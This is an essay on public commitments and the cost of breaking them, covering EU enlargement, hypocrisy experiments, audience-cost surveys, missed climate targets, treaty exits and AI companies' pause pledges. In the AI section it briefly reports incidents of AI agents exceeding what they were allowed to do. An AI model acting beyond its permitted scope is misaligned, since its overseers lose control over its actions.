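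Admitting that a rule has exceptions may be riskier than admitting to having broken it. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, people who take a nuanced moral position can face worse social consequences than hypocrites do. This gives leaders a reason to condemn in absolute terms, even if they expect to want an exception later.

### How past words can trap a government

*The Community Trap* (Schimmelfennig, 2001) is the best-known study of governments constrained by their own words. It examines why the European Union (EU) opened the way to membership for ten formerly communist countries in 1998, when most of its members had reasons to resist. In the early 1990s, only three of the twelve members, Britain, Denmark and Germany, wanted an early commitment. Poorer members expected to lose farm subsidies and regional aid, and estimates of the extra cost ranged from a fifth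 to two-thirds of the existing budget. The applicants couldn't force the EU to commit, because most of them did 40 to 65 per cent of their trade with it, while the whole region accounted for no more than about 5 per cent of EU members' external trade.

Schimmelfennig's answer is "rhetorical action", the strategic use of arguments based on a community's own values. During the Cold War, Western European leaders deplored the division of Europe and described their community as open to every European democracy. They did not have to act on these statements while communist governments ruled the East. After 1989, the applicants and sympathetic officials quoted the statements back to them. Jacques Delors, who led the European Commission, complained about governments "making fine speeches with a sob in your voice on Sunday" and opposing trade concessions on Monday.

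In Schimmelfennig's account, the reluctant governments stopped objecting in public because an open veto would have damaged their standing as members, but they did not change their minds. He calls this rhetorical entrapment. It happened in steps that were too small to refuse, and each one made it more embarrassing to retreat. France resisted any commitment by the Community as a whole, but in 1991 it felt obliged to support membership for Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland in its separate treaties with them. Hungary's prime minister then said publicly that he trusted the French president's word. The following year, the Commission wrote a report that treated eventual membership as almost settled, and the member governments hardly discussed it.

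Schimmelfennig acknowledges that he has no direct evidence of what leaders were thinking. His main evidence is that nobody openly opposed enlargement, which would also be true if governments thought a distant promise would not burden them. The trap also had a limited effect, since governments found it much harder to agree on minor trade concessions than on the principle of membership. Still, eight of the ten countries joined in 2004 and the other two in 2007.

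A government can escape the trap by reinterpreting the standard, denying that it applies or appealing to a competing value. France, for example, argued that admitting new members could weaken cooperation among existing ones. Schimmelfennig expects these moves to work less well when the standard is clear and the speaker has to stay consistent across different settings.

Risse, Ropp and Sikkink described a longer version of this process in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), based on case studies of eleven countries. A repressive government at first denies that outsiders have any right to criticise it. Under pressure, it makes tactical concessions, such as freeing some prisoners. It may then ratify treaties and change its laws, and eventually its police and courts may follow the new rules. Words start to matter at the tactical stage, because a government that disputes whether its police tortured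 a particular prisoner has implicitly accepted that torture is wrong, and its critics can build on that.

Governments can get stuck at any stage. *The Persistent Power of Human Rights*, a 2013 follow-up by the same editors, focuses more on the gap between commitment and compliance, including cases where a government cannot control its own security forces.

### Experiments on hypocrisy

Psychologists have tested a similar idea in individuals with a method called hypocrisy induction. Participants publicly recommend something they already believe in, and the researchers remind them of times they failed to do it. In theory, this contrast creates cognitive dissonance, an unpleasant tension between inconsistent thoughts, which people relieve by behaving better.

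*Overcoming denial and increasing the intention to use condoms through the induction of hypocrisy* (Aronson, Fried and Stone, 1991) found that the method strengthened students' intentions to use condoms. Stone and colleagues (1994) later let students buy condoms at a large discount. In the hypocrisy group, 83 per cent bought some, significantly more than in any of the three comparison groups.

In *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation* (1992), Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues measured everyday behaviour more directly. During a drought in California, they approached 80 female swimmers on their way to the showers. Some signed a flyer urging others to take shorter showers, some answered questions that reminded them of the water they wasted, some did both and some did neither. A second researcher, who did not know which group each swimmer was in, secretly timed their showers.

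According to Stanford SPARQ's *Revealing Hypocrisy Boosts Water Conservation*, swimmers who both signed and answered questions showered for an average of 3 minutes 41 seconds, compared with 5 minutes for those who did neither. Those who did only one averaged about 4 minutes. Dickerson and colleagues stress that only the combination differed significantly from doing nothing. But it beat each single step by only about 20 seconds, and the groups were small, so the experiment is weak evidence that hypocrisy adds much to a reminder or a signature.

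Later research strengthens that doubt. *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy* (Priolo, Pelt and colleagues, 2019) pooled 38 studies and found that the method changes both intentions and behaviour. However, the results suggest that reminding people of their lapses can change both even if they haven't preached first. Too few studies had measured discomfort to show whether hypocrisy caused it.

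A prediction of dissonance theory, which underlies the method, has also failed to replicate. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 39 laboratories tested a related procedure on 4,898 people, who wrote essays against their own opinions. The theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse will shift their attitudes more than people who feel they have to write, but the laboratories found no significant difference. This makes the usual explanation of the hypocrisy experiments less secure, though it doesn't refute the experiments themselves, which used another procedure.

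Working out a standard with other people may strengthen the effect. Fointiat (2008), in *Being Together in a Situation of Induced Hypocrisy*, asked French students to argue for obeying traffic rules, list their own violations and then volunteer to hand out road-safety flyers. Of those who wrote their arguments alone, 8 of 24 volunteered, barely more than the 6 of 24 in a group that wrote arguments but listed no violations. Of those who developed the arguments together, 14 of 22 volunteered. The study was small, and students who had just talked together may have copied one another.

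These experiments also differ from public accusations of hypocrisy. The participants already supported the standard, and meeting it only required them to shower for a minute less or spend an afternoon on some flyers. Stone told Medical Xpress (2008) that the key is to remind people privately, without humiliating them. A government accused of hypocrisy by a rival may put its effort into defending itself instead.

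### Two American condemnations

In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris in orbit. The United States condemned the test as dangerous and irresponsible. Five months later, it pledged not to conduct destructive tests of this kind itself. Other governments made the same pledge, and in December 2022 the United Nations General Assembly called on all states to do so.

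By contrast, criticizing the use of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, did not stop the United States from deciding to supply them. When reporters asked in February 2022 about Russia's possible use of them in Ukraine, the White House press secretary said it could be a war crime. The American ambassador to the United Nations soon said such weapons had no place on the battlefield. In July 2023, the United States announced that it would supply them to Ukraine.

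The clearest difference between the two cases is how much harm restraint could do. The United States had last destroyed a satellite in 2008, already knew how to do it, and had more satellites to lose to debris than any other country. Its pledge was also narrow, since it could keep its missiles and test them without hitting a satellite. In 2023, by contrast, Ukraine was running short of ordinary shells and might have lost territory if the United States had withheld cluster munitions.

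The United States could also escape its own standard more easily on cluster munitions than on satellites. It had never joined the 2008 treaty that bans cluster munitions. American officials argued that their shells left fewer unexploded bombs than Russia's, and that Ukraine would use them on its own land and avoid cities. In effect, they claimed the United States had condemned only how Russia used the weapon, although the ambassador's words had gone further. On satellites, the government had turned its condemnation into an explicit promise, which left less room for argument.

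Neither case shows what condemnation achieved by itself. The United States has so many satellites that it had good reason both to condemn Russia's test and to want a rule against such tests, so it might have made the pledge anyway. Its earlier criticism of Russia may have delayed its supply of cluster munitions to Ukraine, which had been requesting them for months, but objections from allies and members of Congress could also explain the delay.

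Condemnation has mixed effects on its targets. Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) examined 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 and found that governments shamed for human rights abuses often improved some political rights while continuing or increasing political violence. In *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), Terman argues that criticism works best when it comes from a country's friends, who are often reluctant to risk the relationship. Rivals criticise more freely but are more likely to provoke defiance. Condemning a rival may therefore have little effect on the rival, and any effect it does have may be mainly on the country that condemns.

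### AI leaders who deplore the race

In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. No company offered to go first, and the Future of Life Institute points out that all three attached heavy conditions. A pause would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that others could verify.

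On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports that the letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and, according to Fortune (2026), the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* says that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies.

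The companies kept building more powerful models, and their political activity did not always match the letter. The Future of Life Institute judged that public reassurances from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI differed from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund Leading the Future, a political group launched in 2025 that opposes state AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards, but in the same month it weakened its own pledge to pause. Willison recounts on his blog that shortly before the letter appeared, Amodei was warning about authoritarian governments building more powerful AI than the United States, a common argument for racing.

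By September, OpenAI had dropped its opposition to California safety bills, according to AI Central, a blog critical of the companies. This could be a sign of entrapment, since it is awkward to ask for a slowdown while fighting milder rules. But it also came amid a series of incidents in which AI agents (systems that act on their own) went beyond what they were allowed to do, which may have changed the company's view of regulation.

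AI Central's less flattering explanation is that the large companies want rules that they already satisfy and that would burden smaller competitors. As evidence, it cites the White House Accord of 29 September, in which six companies voluntarily agreed to internal controls and outside audits. The 308-word text sets no deadlines and commits them to less than several of them had publicly demanded. But signing a weak agreement doesn't show that a company lobbied for it, because it may have been the only agreement on offer.

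The companies' best defence against the charge of hypocrisy is that only joint restraint makes sense. Suppose the risk of a disaster is 10 per cent if five companies race, 9 per cent if one drops out and 1 per cent if all five stop. A company that stops alone gives up its business to reduce the risk by one percentage point. If it was the most careful of the five, the risk might not fall at all. It can therefore deplore the race and stay in it without contradicting itself. Leaders who openly say they are doing this also resemble Jordan's honest hypocrites, so the public may not judge them very harshly.

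This defence excuses a company for not stopping alone, but not for obstructing a joint stop. A company that sincerely wants a joint stop should be willing to help design ways to verify it and to support laws that would bind its rivals as much as itself. Its lobbying is therefore better evidence of whether it is sincere than its decision to keep training models. Opposing one bill is weak evidence of insincerity, because the bill may be badly written or fail to bind foreign competitors. Opposing every binding proposal without ever offering an alternative would be stronger evidence.

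Entrapment also needs people who keep quoting past statements, as the applicants and the Commission did in Europe. The employees who signed the letter could do this. A copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) on the day it appeared shows 533 signatories from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, though nearly a quarter of all signatories were anonymous and so had not put their public reputations at stake. *Vicarious hypocrisy*, by Focella, Stone and colleagues, found that people who saw a similar member of their own group break a rule about sunscreen came to support the rule more strongly. Employees who think their company is betraying the letter might react the same way.

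For now, they would have trouble proving a betrayal because, as the Future of Life Institute notes, the companies' proposals do not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. The reluctant governments Schimmelfennig studied faced applicants who could name the date they wanted to join. Unless it faces an equally definite demand, a company can keep endorsing a slowdown and saying that the conditions for one have not yet been met.

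## Who punishes a broken promise, and how much?

In survey experiments, a president who breaks a public threat loses the approval of roughly one respondent in five, though a good explanation can win it back. Companies that missed their climate targets suffered almost no detectable penalty, partly because hardly anyone noticed. For AI companies, the evidence consists of resignations and share prices, and apparently no controlled study has measured how any audience reacts when one breaks a safety commitment.

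### Voters

Audience costs are hard to observe in real crises. A leader who expects voters to punish a bluff severely will avoid bluffing, so the cases with the heaviest penalties rarely happen. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) avoided this problem with a survey experiment on Americans. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the US president said the United States would stay out. In the other, he threatened to send troops if the attack continued. The United States stayed out in both versions, so any difference in opinion must come from the abandoned threat.

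The empty threat lowered support for the president by 16 percentage points. Tomz also varied the invader's type of government, motives and power, and whether American interests were at stake. He found a penalty across a wide range of conditions, and it was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down.

A safety pledge is usually a promise of restraint, such as not releasing a dangerous model, so it is more like a promise to stay out of a war than a threat to invade. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) tested both in *Backing Out or Backing In?*. They gave 2,226 Americans, recruited online, the same kind of invasion story, but some read that the president promised to stay out and then sent troops anyway.

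| What the president said | What he did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| Threatened to send troops | Stayed out | 29% |
| Threatened to send troops | Sent troops | 53% |
| Promised to stay out | Sent troops | 41% |

The president lost 22 points for breaking the threat and 12 for breaking the promise of restraint. Levy and colleagues suggest that the threat was easier to hold him to because it specified what would trigger action. Respondents may have understood "we will stay out" to mean "for now".

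Even the 12-point penalty may not be reliable. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, repeated the experiment in summer 2021. It again found a penalty for breaking a threat, but respondents were no less supportive of a president who broke a promise to stay out than of one who acted consistently. If people react to companies the same way, the public may be least likely to punish a company for breaking a promise to refrain from something, which is the kind of promise that matters most for AI safety.

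### What voters are punishing

A president who threatens force and then backs down has done two things that voters might dislike. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, therefore divide the penalty into two parts:

measured penalty = cost of being inconsistent + cost of having threatened force at all

Kertzer and Brutger call the second part a belligerence cost. Tomz's comparison can't separate it from the cost of inconsistency, because only one of his presidents made a threat. Kertzer and Brutger's experiment was designed to separate them, and they concluded that the earlier studies may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency. The balance between the two costs also depends on the audience, since people who favour force and people who oppose it object to different things. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?*, a 2019 article in the *Journal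 of Peace Research*, likewise argues that the stories used in earlier surveys combined separate reasons for disapproval.

In the table above, a president who threatened force and used it was about as popular as one who stayed out, which suggests that Levy's respondents did not, on average, mind the threat itself. But if half the audience likes threats and the other half dislikes them equally, the two reactions cancel out and the belligerence cost appears to be zero.

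A company could gain support overall by dropping a pledge to pause development if its investors thought from the start that the pledge was a mistake, even if they dislike the inconsistency.

Chaudoin's *Promises or Policies?* (2014) compared respondents who learned that a trade restriction would violate an international agreement with respondents who did not. The information had little effect on people with strong views on trade. It had more effect on people without such views, who are perhaps also less likely to follow the issue in real life.

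Tingley and Tomz (2022) ran survey experiments about the Paris Agreement, which has no penalties for countries that miss their targets and relies on social pressure. Criticism from foreign governments increased Americans' support for complying, so outsiders may be able to strengthen an audience's reaction to a broken commitment, at least in a survey where everyone hears the criticism. Bearce and Cook (2015), who also studied audience costs in environmental agreements, described the earlier experimental evidence as somewhat mixed.

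According to *Is There a Trump Effect?*, an article on polarisation and audience costs, earlier research consistently found that people, whichever party they support, disapprove of leaders who endanger the country's credibility. However, most of those studies asked about an unnamed president, and voters may be more forgiving of a real one they admire.

### Do leaders pay these costs in real crises?

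Survey respondents read a short scenario in which the president's broken promise is almost the only thing to judge, while real voters also see what the policy achieved. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in international crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any.

They argue that voters care much more about whether a policy turns out well than about whether the leader was consistent. They found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. When the public did punish a leader, it had usually wanted a tough policy before the threat, so it may have been punishing weakness, as it would have done without any threat.

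Leaders also rarely make threats that fully commit them to act. They warn of "grave consequences" without saying what these are or what would trigger them. If they later back down, they can claim that the opponent's action was not the kind they had warned against, or that a small measure, such as boycotting the Olympics, fulfilled the threat. AI companies have defended disputed releases in a similar way. OpenAI called its framework's wording ambiguous, and xAI said that its limit on dishonesty did not apply to a coding model.

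The historical record doesn't prove that audience costs are unimportant. Leaders may word their threats vaguely because they fear being punished for backing down, and that fear would shape their behaviour even if nobody were ever punished. Snyder and Borghard reply that vagueness is sensible anyway, because a leader who commits too early could end up in an unnecessary war. Both explanations predict vague threats and few punishments, so it is hard to tell from history alone which is right.

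A leader deciding whether to back down from a threat also has to consider the consequences of carrying it out. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, criticise Tomz for measuring the penalty for backing down without comparing it with the penalty for going to war. Levy and colleagues did include a president who sent troops, and he was 24 points more popular than the one who backed down. But their story ended before anyone learned how many soldiers died or whether the war succeeded. A president who expected heavy casualties and defeat might reasonably prefer the penalty for backing down.

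### Investors and the press

Corporate climate targets offer a better test of what happens to companies that break promises, because the targets have dates and numbers. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) covers 1,041 companies with targets for cutting their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Its data come from the companies' reports to CDP, an organisation that collects environmental disclosures, and include only targets that lasted more than three years and covered most of a company's direct emissions or most of those from the energy it bought.

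By their own accounts, 633 companies (61 per cent) met their targets and 88 (8.5 per cent) missed them. The other 320 (31 per cent) stopped reporting without disclosing the result. When 2020 came, for example, the financial statements of Finnair, Finland's national airline, did not mention its target for that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had set two new targets, for 2025 and 2045.

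Some companies may have replaced a missing target with a more ambitious one. But in the cases where Jiang and colleagues could calculate the result from disclosed emissions, 63 per cent of the companies would have fallen short. If the same were true of all 320, about 290 of the 1,041 companies would have missed their targets, more than three times the number that reported doing so. The pandemic does not explain most of the disappearances, since only 15 per cent of them happened in 2020.

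Jiang and colleagues then looked for penalties. Share prices did not move significantly in the three days around the release of the results. Compared with companies that met their targets, those that missed them saw no significant worsening in the tone of media coverage or in environmental ratings, and no significant increase in environmental shareholder proposals. But companies that missed unambitious targets did receive lower environmental scores from MSCI, a ratings firm.

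These results can't rule out small penalties, because only 88 companies openly failed. But announcing targets had improved media sentiment and environmental ratings, so a company could gain credit for a promise and keep most of it after failing. Share prices did not respond significantly to the announcements or the failures. Investors may never have believed that the targets affected a company's value, in which case they had no reason to sell when it missed one.

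The most likely reason for the lack of penalties is that few people knew about the failures. Journalists covered only 3 of the 88, or about 3 per cent. If companies could be exposed only by the press, the loss from exposure would have to be more than 29 times the gain from breaking a promise to give a company reason to keep it. Investors and campaigners can learn of a failure in other ways, so the chance of exposure was probably higher, but it would have to be far higher to deter many companies.

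Only 26 of the 88 companies admitted in their sustainability reports that they had missed their targets. The press covered three of those 26 (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear) and none of the others. This gives companies a reason to keep quiet about missed targets, and makes honest companies look worse than evasive ones.

Companies may have suffered when the press did report their missed targets. Over the 12 trading days around the coverage, Kraft Heinz's shares fell by 5.8 per cent and FedEx's by 4.2 per cent, after adjusting for movements in the wider market. Both companies also faced environmental shareholder proposals the next year. Two companies are too few to show that the missed targets caused these falls, since share prices often move by this much for other reasons.

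Weak penalties could also attract less sincere promises. Jiang and colleagues found that companies that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records. Those companies may have noticed that others faced little penalty for missing targets. Alternatively, the cleanest companies may have been the first to set targets, just as the more committed electric utilities were the first to join the Climate Challenge programme. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84 per cent of the large American companies in the S&P 500 disclosed a climate target in 2025, and warns that many of these targets are at risk.

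### Customers

Customers dislike companies that contradict themselves, at least in experiments. In *Corporate Hypocrisy* (2009), Wagner, Lutz and Weitz showed participants a company's statement about its social responsibility and a report of behaviour that contradicted it. Participants thought the company more hypocritical if they read the statement first, which is the order in which people usually hear about a broken pledge. Perceived hypocrisy worsened their attitudes towards the company, so a statement of good intentions could do the company more harm than good.

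The experiments measured opinions of a company rather than purchases. A customer may disapprove of a company and still buy from it because its product is cheaper or better, or because switching is a nuisance. Customers also have to find out about the broken promise, as with the missed climate targets, whereas the experiments showed participants the evidence.

OpenAI's customers had a chance to react to a reportedly broken promise in 2024. The company had promised in July 2023 to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received anything close to that amount. By then, the team's two leaders were leaving and OpenAI was dissolving it. ChatGPT still grew from about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to about 200 million in August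 2024.

The number of users still doubled, though some customers may have left in protest and growth might have been faster without the bad publicity. Most users had probably never heard of the promise, which concerned the company's internal research and made no visible difference to the product.

### Employees

Employees are better placed than customers to notice a breach. Jan Leike, one of the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote publicly when he resigned that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, so OpenAI lost an experienced researcher to a competitor.

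Employees who resign or speak out can lose a lot of money. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign exit agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. This deterred the people most likely to know about broken promises from revealing them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the restriction after journalists exposed it in May 2024.

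Employees have much more power when they act together. In 2018, about 4,000 people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles pledging not to build AI for weapons. This is good evidence that staff can pressure a company into making a commitment.

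Employees who can win a pledge may not be able to enforce it. Google removed its weapons pledge in February 2025 and did not restore it when some employees objected. By then, Google may have had less reason to fear a protest. It had laid off thousands of people, and in 2024 it had fired about 50 after a protest over a contract with the Israeli government.

Staff may also use their power for purposes other than enforcing safety commitments. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. They probably had many motives, including loyalty to Altman and the value of their shares. Staff can therefore force an AI company to reverse a major decision, but whether they would do so over a weakened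 safety policy depends on how many of them care more about the policy than about the company's success.

### Why the AI evidence is hard to interpret

Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by about 7 per cent the day after Google removed its weapons pledge. Alphabet had also published its quarterly results on the day Google dropped the pledge, and commentators blamed the fall on disappointing cloud revenue and a plan to spend $75 billion on investment. It is impossible to tell from the share price how much of the fall, if any, came from investors punishing the broken commitment.

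Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, so there was no daily share price from which to judge investors' reaction. It came first in that summer's AI Safety Index, although the reviewers criticised weakened pledges. Keeping the pledge might have raised its grade, but a company that competes for safety experts' approval only needs to look better than its rivals, and several of them had no comparable pledge to weaken.

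Resignations are also difficult to count as penalties. People leave fast-growing companies all the time, and those who leave over safety often have several complaints. A researcher would need to know how many people would have left if the company had kept its promise. A survey experiment would be easier. Researchers could describe an AI company that releases a risky model, tell only some respondents that it had promised not to, and compare the two groups' willingness to buy from it or work for it.

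### When people accept an explanation

Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) showed how much an explanation can help a leader who changes course. In their experiment, a president who backed down from a threat after citing new information had 39 per cent approval, compared with 33 per cent for one who stayed out from the start. The difference is not statistically significant, but the explanation evidently prevented a large penalty for backing down.

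Levy and colleagues tested whether people are more accepting of a broken threat, or a broken promise to stay out, when the president cites new information. Approval for abandoning a threat rose from 29 to 65 per cent, well above the 51 per cent for a president who had never made a threat. Approval for breaking a promise to stay out rose from 41 to 51 per cent, almost the same as for a president who had threatened to send troops and did so. Respondents therefore seem to have wanted good judgement more than consistency.

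That result depends on an unusually convincing explanation. Respondents read that the president had received new information about American interests and that military experts agreed with his new policy. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested these separately, and each reduced the penalty, the new information slightly more. Nobody in the story disputed the information. A company that says "the science has changed" will usually face critics who disagree, and it may be the only party with access to the evidence.

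The earlier example of an observer judging a company's reputation shows why outside confirmation matters. In that example, a breach lowered the observer's belief that the company was committed, rather than an opportunist, from 0.6 to 0.2. Suppose that both types of company have a genuine reason to break their promise 10 per cent of the time, and always break it when they do. Committed companies otherwise keep it, but opportunists break it another 50 per cent of the time and invent an excuse.

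If the observer can't tell genuine reasons from invented ones, the excuse is worthless. Every company that breaks its promise offers one, and the observer's belief still falls to 0.2. If an independent expert can check, a confirmed reason leaves the belief at

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.6

If the excuse passes the check, the company loses nothing, because both types were equally likely to have a genuine reason. If it fails, the company is shown to be an opportunist, and the belief that it is sincere falls to zero. Real checks are sometimes wrong, and real companies do not divide neatly into two types. Even so, a company that expects to need a good excuse one day has a reason to let outsiders examine its evidence, and an observer has reason to be suspicious if it refuses.

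## What happens after governments and industries abandon a commitment?

States that leave a treaty lose some cooperation from the remaining members, but other countries seldom follow. Industry pledges can collapse much faster than treaties, especially when the largest members leave under political pressure. Governments and companies often change their conduct before they formally abandon a commitment, so it is hard to tell how much difference the abandonment itself makes.

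### What states lose by leaving treaties

A state that leaves a treaty usually breaks no law, because most treaties let members leave after giving notice. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt (2023) tested whether the departing state's partners nonetheless become less willing to cooperate with it. He used United Nations records of 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010, and focused on 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty while the other members stayed.

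After each exit, Schmidt counted how often the remaining members joined other treaties that the departing country already belonged to. Schmidt compared them with countries outside the abandoned treaty that had traded and cooperated with the departing country about as much over the previous four years. In the seven years after an exit, the remaining members joined 7.9 per cent fewer of these treaties relative to the outsiders. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means 29 fewer ratifications than the 368 expected. The outsiders did not noticeably change their behaviour.

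Schmidt argues that members react because they experience the breach directly and are harmed by it, while outsiders only hear about it. The effect was larger when a major power left or when the treaty had many members. Exits from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation in other fields, much more than exits from human rights and environmental treaties did.

In 1966, France withdrew from the NATO treaty on the status of allied forces. President Johnson ordered American officials to avoid reprisals, but senior American and West German officials still pushed for tougher terms to punish France. Western-aligned countries outside NATO said almost nothing. NATO members joined fewer treaties with France for several years, but their cooperation returned to its earlier level by 1972.

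A fall of 8 per cent is modest, and the count gives a minor treaty the same weight as a major one. It also measures trust only indirectly, since a country's decision to join a treaty with dozens of members depends on much besides its opinion of one of them. Schmidt found no general decline in cooperation before the exits, so a gradual drift apart is an unlikely explanation. However, a sudden change in the departing country's foreign policy could still have caused both the exit and the fall in cooperation.

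von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, studied exits from international organisations, such as the World Health Organization. They found that withdrawal was associated with worse ratings of a country's political risk and lower investor confidence. Withdrawing countries were also less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, though on average they suffered little material loss. This suggests that some outsiders do react, perhaps because analysts who rate countries pay closer attention than most governments. But countries tend to leave when they are losing power and drifting away from the other members, and either could hurt their ratings and their chances of election without any exit.

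In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count 387 withdrawals from international organizations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. About half of the countries later rejoined. Most withdrawals involved one country with its own grievance, but other countries were more likely to leave after a powerful state did. After the United Kingdom left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left over the next five years. They may have been following Britain, or may have shared its dissatisfaction and would have left anyway.

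### Does a bad reputation carry over?

Some scholars doubt that breaking a commitment in one dispute has much effect on the next. Mercer argued in the 1990s that leaders explain an opponent's retreat by the circumstances, so they do not expect the opponent to retreat again. Press studied the crises of the 1930s and the Cold War and found that leaders judged their opponents' threats by military power and the interests at stake. He found no sign that they relied on whether the opponent had backed down before.

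Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (*Revisiting Reputation*, 2015) reply that Press looked at the wrong moment. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned that Britain would not fight because it had given way over Suez and Rhodesia. Once the crisis began, Argentine officials said only that Britain did not care enough about the islands. A historian who read only the records of the crisis would miss the earlier reasoning. Britain did fight, so the example also shows that a reputation can mislead.

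In records of 2,332 military incidents between 1816 and 2001, a country that had backed down the previous year without using force was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as a similar country that had not backed down for ten years. The increase was still about 60 per cent when challenges from the country it had yielded to were excluded, so uninvolved countries seem to have drawn lessons too. A change of leader did not remove the added risk.

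The effect was much stronger when the issue was the same. A country that had backed down over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Backing down over something else had a far smaller effect on territorial challenges that was not quite statistically significant. The fifteenfold figure probably exaggerates the role of reputation, because a country with an unsettled border is likely to face further demands there whether or not it backed down before.

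Experiments suggest that a new leader inherits part of a predecessor's reputation. In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth asked 1,804 Americans to predict whether an imaginary country would back down. When its leader had complete control of foreign policy, a history of standing firm raised estimates of its resolve by 51 percentage points if the same leader was still in office and by 28 points if a new leader had taken over. More than half of the effect therefore survived the change of leader, at least among survey respondents who had little other information.

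These studies concern resolve, meaning a country's willingness to fight, which differs from its willingness to keep a promise. A critic in the magazine War on the Rocks doubted that the statistics in *Revisiting Reputation* measured even resolve. In the same magazine, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo point to research on alliances that is more relevant to promises. It found that other countries seek out states that honour their alliances, and offer those states better terms.

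Schmidt's finding that outsiders barely react to treaty exits is still compatible with this work. Rivals learn much less that they could exploit when a country leaves a treaty under its rules than when it yields to a threat. The departing country may also be reliable in general. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, which identified more than 4,800 treaty withdrawals between 1919 and 2019, found that the countries most prone to leaving were often those most invested in cooperation, such as Canada and Sweden. An observer who took every exit as a sign of unreliability would misjudge some of the most cooperative countries.

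### China's promise on commercial hacking

In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. The agreement did not ban spying on each other's governments. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in May 2014 and was preparing sanctions in the weeks before the agreement.

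FireEye, an American cybersecurity company, reported in June 2016 that the computer break-ins it attributed to groups in China had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye thought that the criminal charges, public exposure of the hackers and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces had also contributed. Its figures covered only the break-ins it had detected, so they would also have fallen if the hackers had become better at hiding.

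The restraint did not last. In November 2018, a senior official at the US National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The following month, American prosecutors charged two men they linked to China's Ministry of State Security over a long hacking campaign against more than 45 technology companies and several government agencies. China denied the accusations. Neither government had formally withdrawn from the agreement.

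In 2015, China could hope to avoid sanctions by showing restraint. By late 2018, the two countries were in a trade war, and China faced heavy American tariffs and had less goodwill to lose. The American government had cited continued Chinese hacking as one of its reasons for the tariffs. The broken promise may have made Chinese assurances on trade less believable, but the United States had so many other complaints that the promise's separate effect is impossible to measure.

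### Leaving the Paris Agreement twice

President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change, but the agreement's waiting periods delayed the exit until November 2020. President Biden brought the country back in February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later.

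American emissions did not surge after the first announcement. They rose in 2018, fell in 2019 and fell sharply in 2020 because of the pandemic. Utilities were replacing coal with gas because it was cheaper, and the agreement had never legally required the United States to meet its target. The withdrawal showed more clearly in government spending. The United States had paid $1 billion of the $3 billion it promised to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries, and paid nothing more during Trump's first term.

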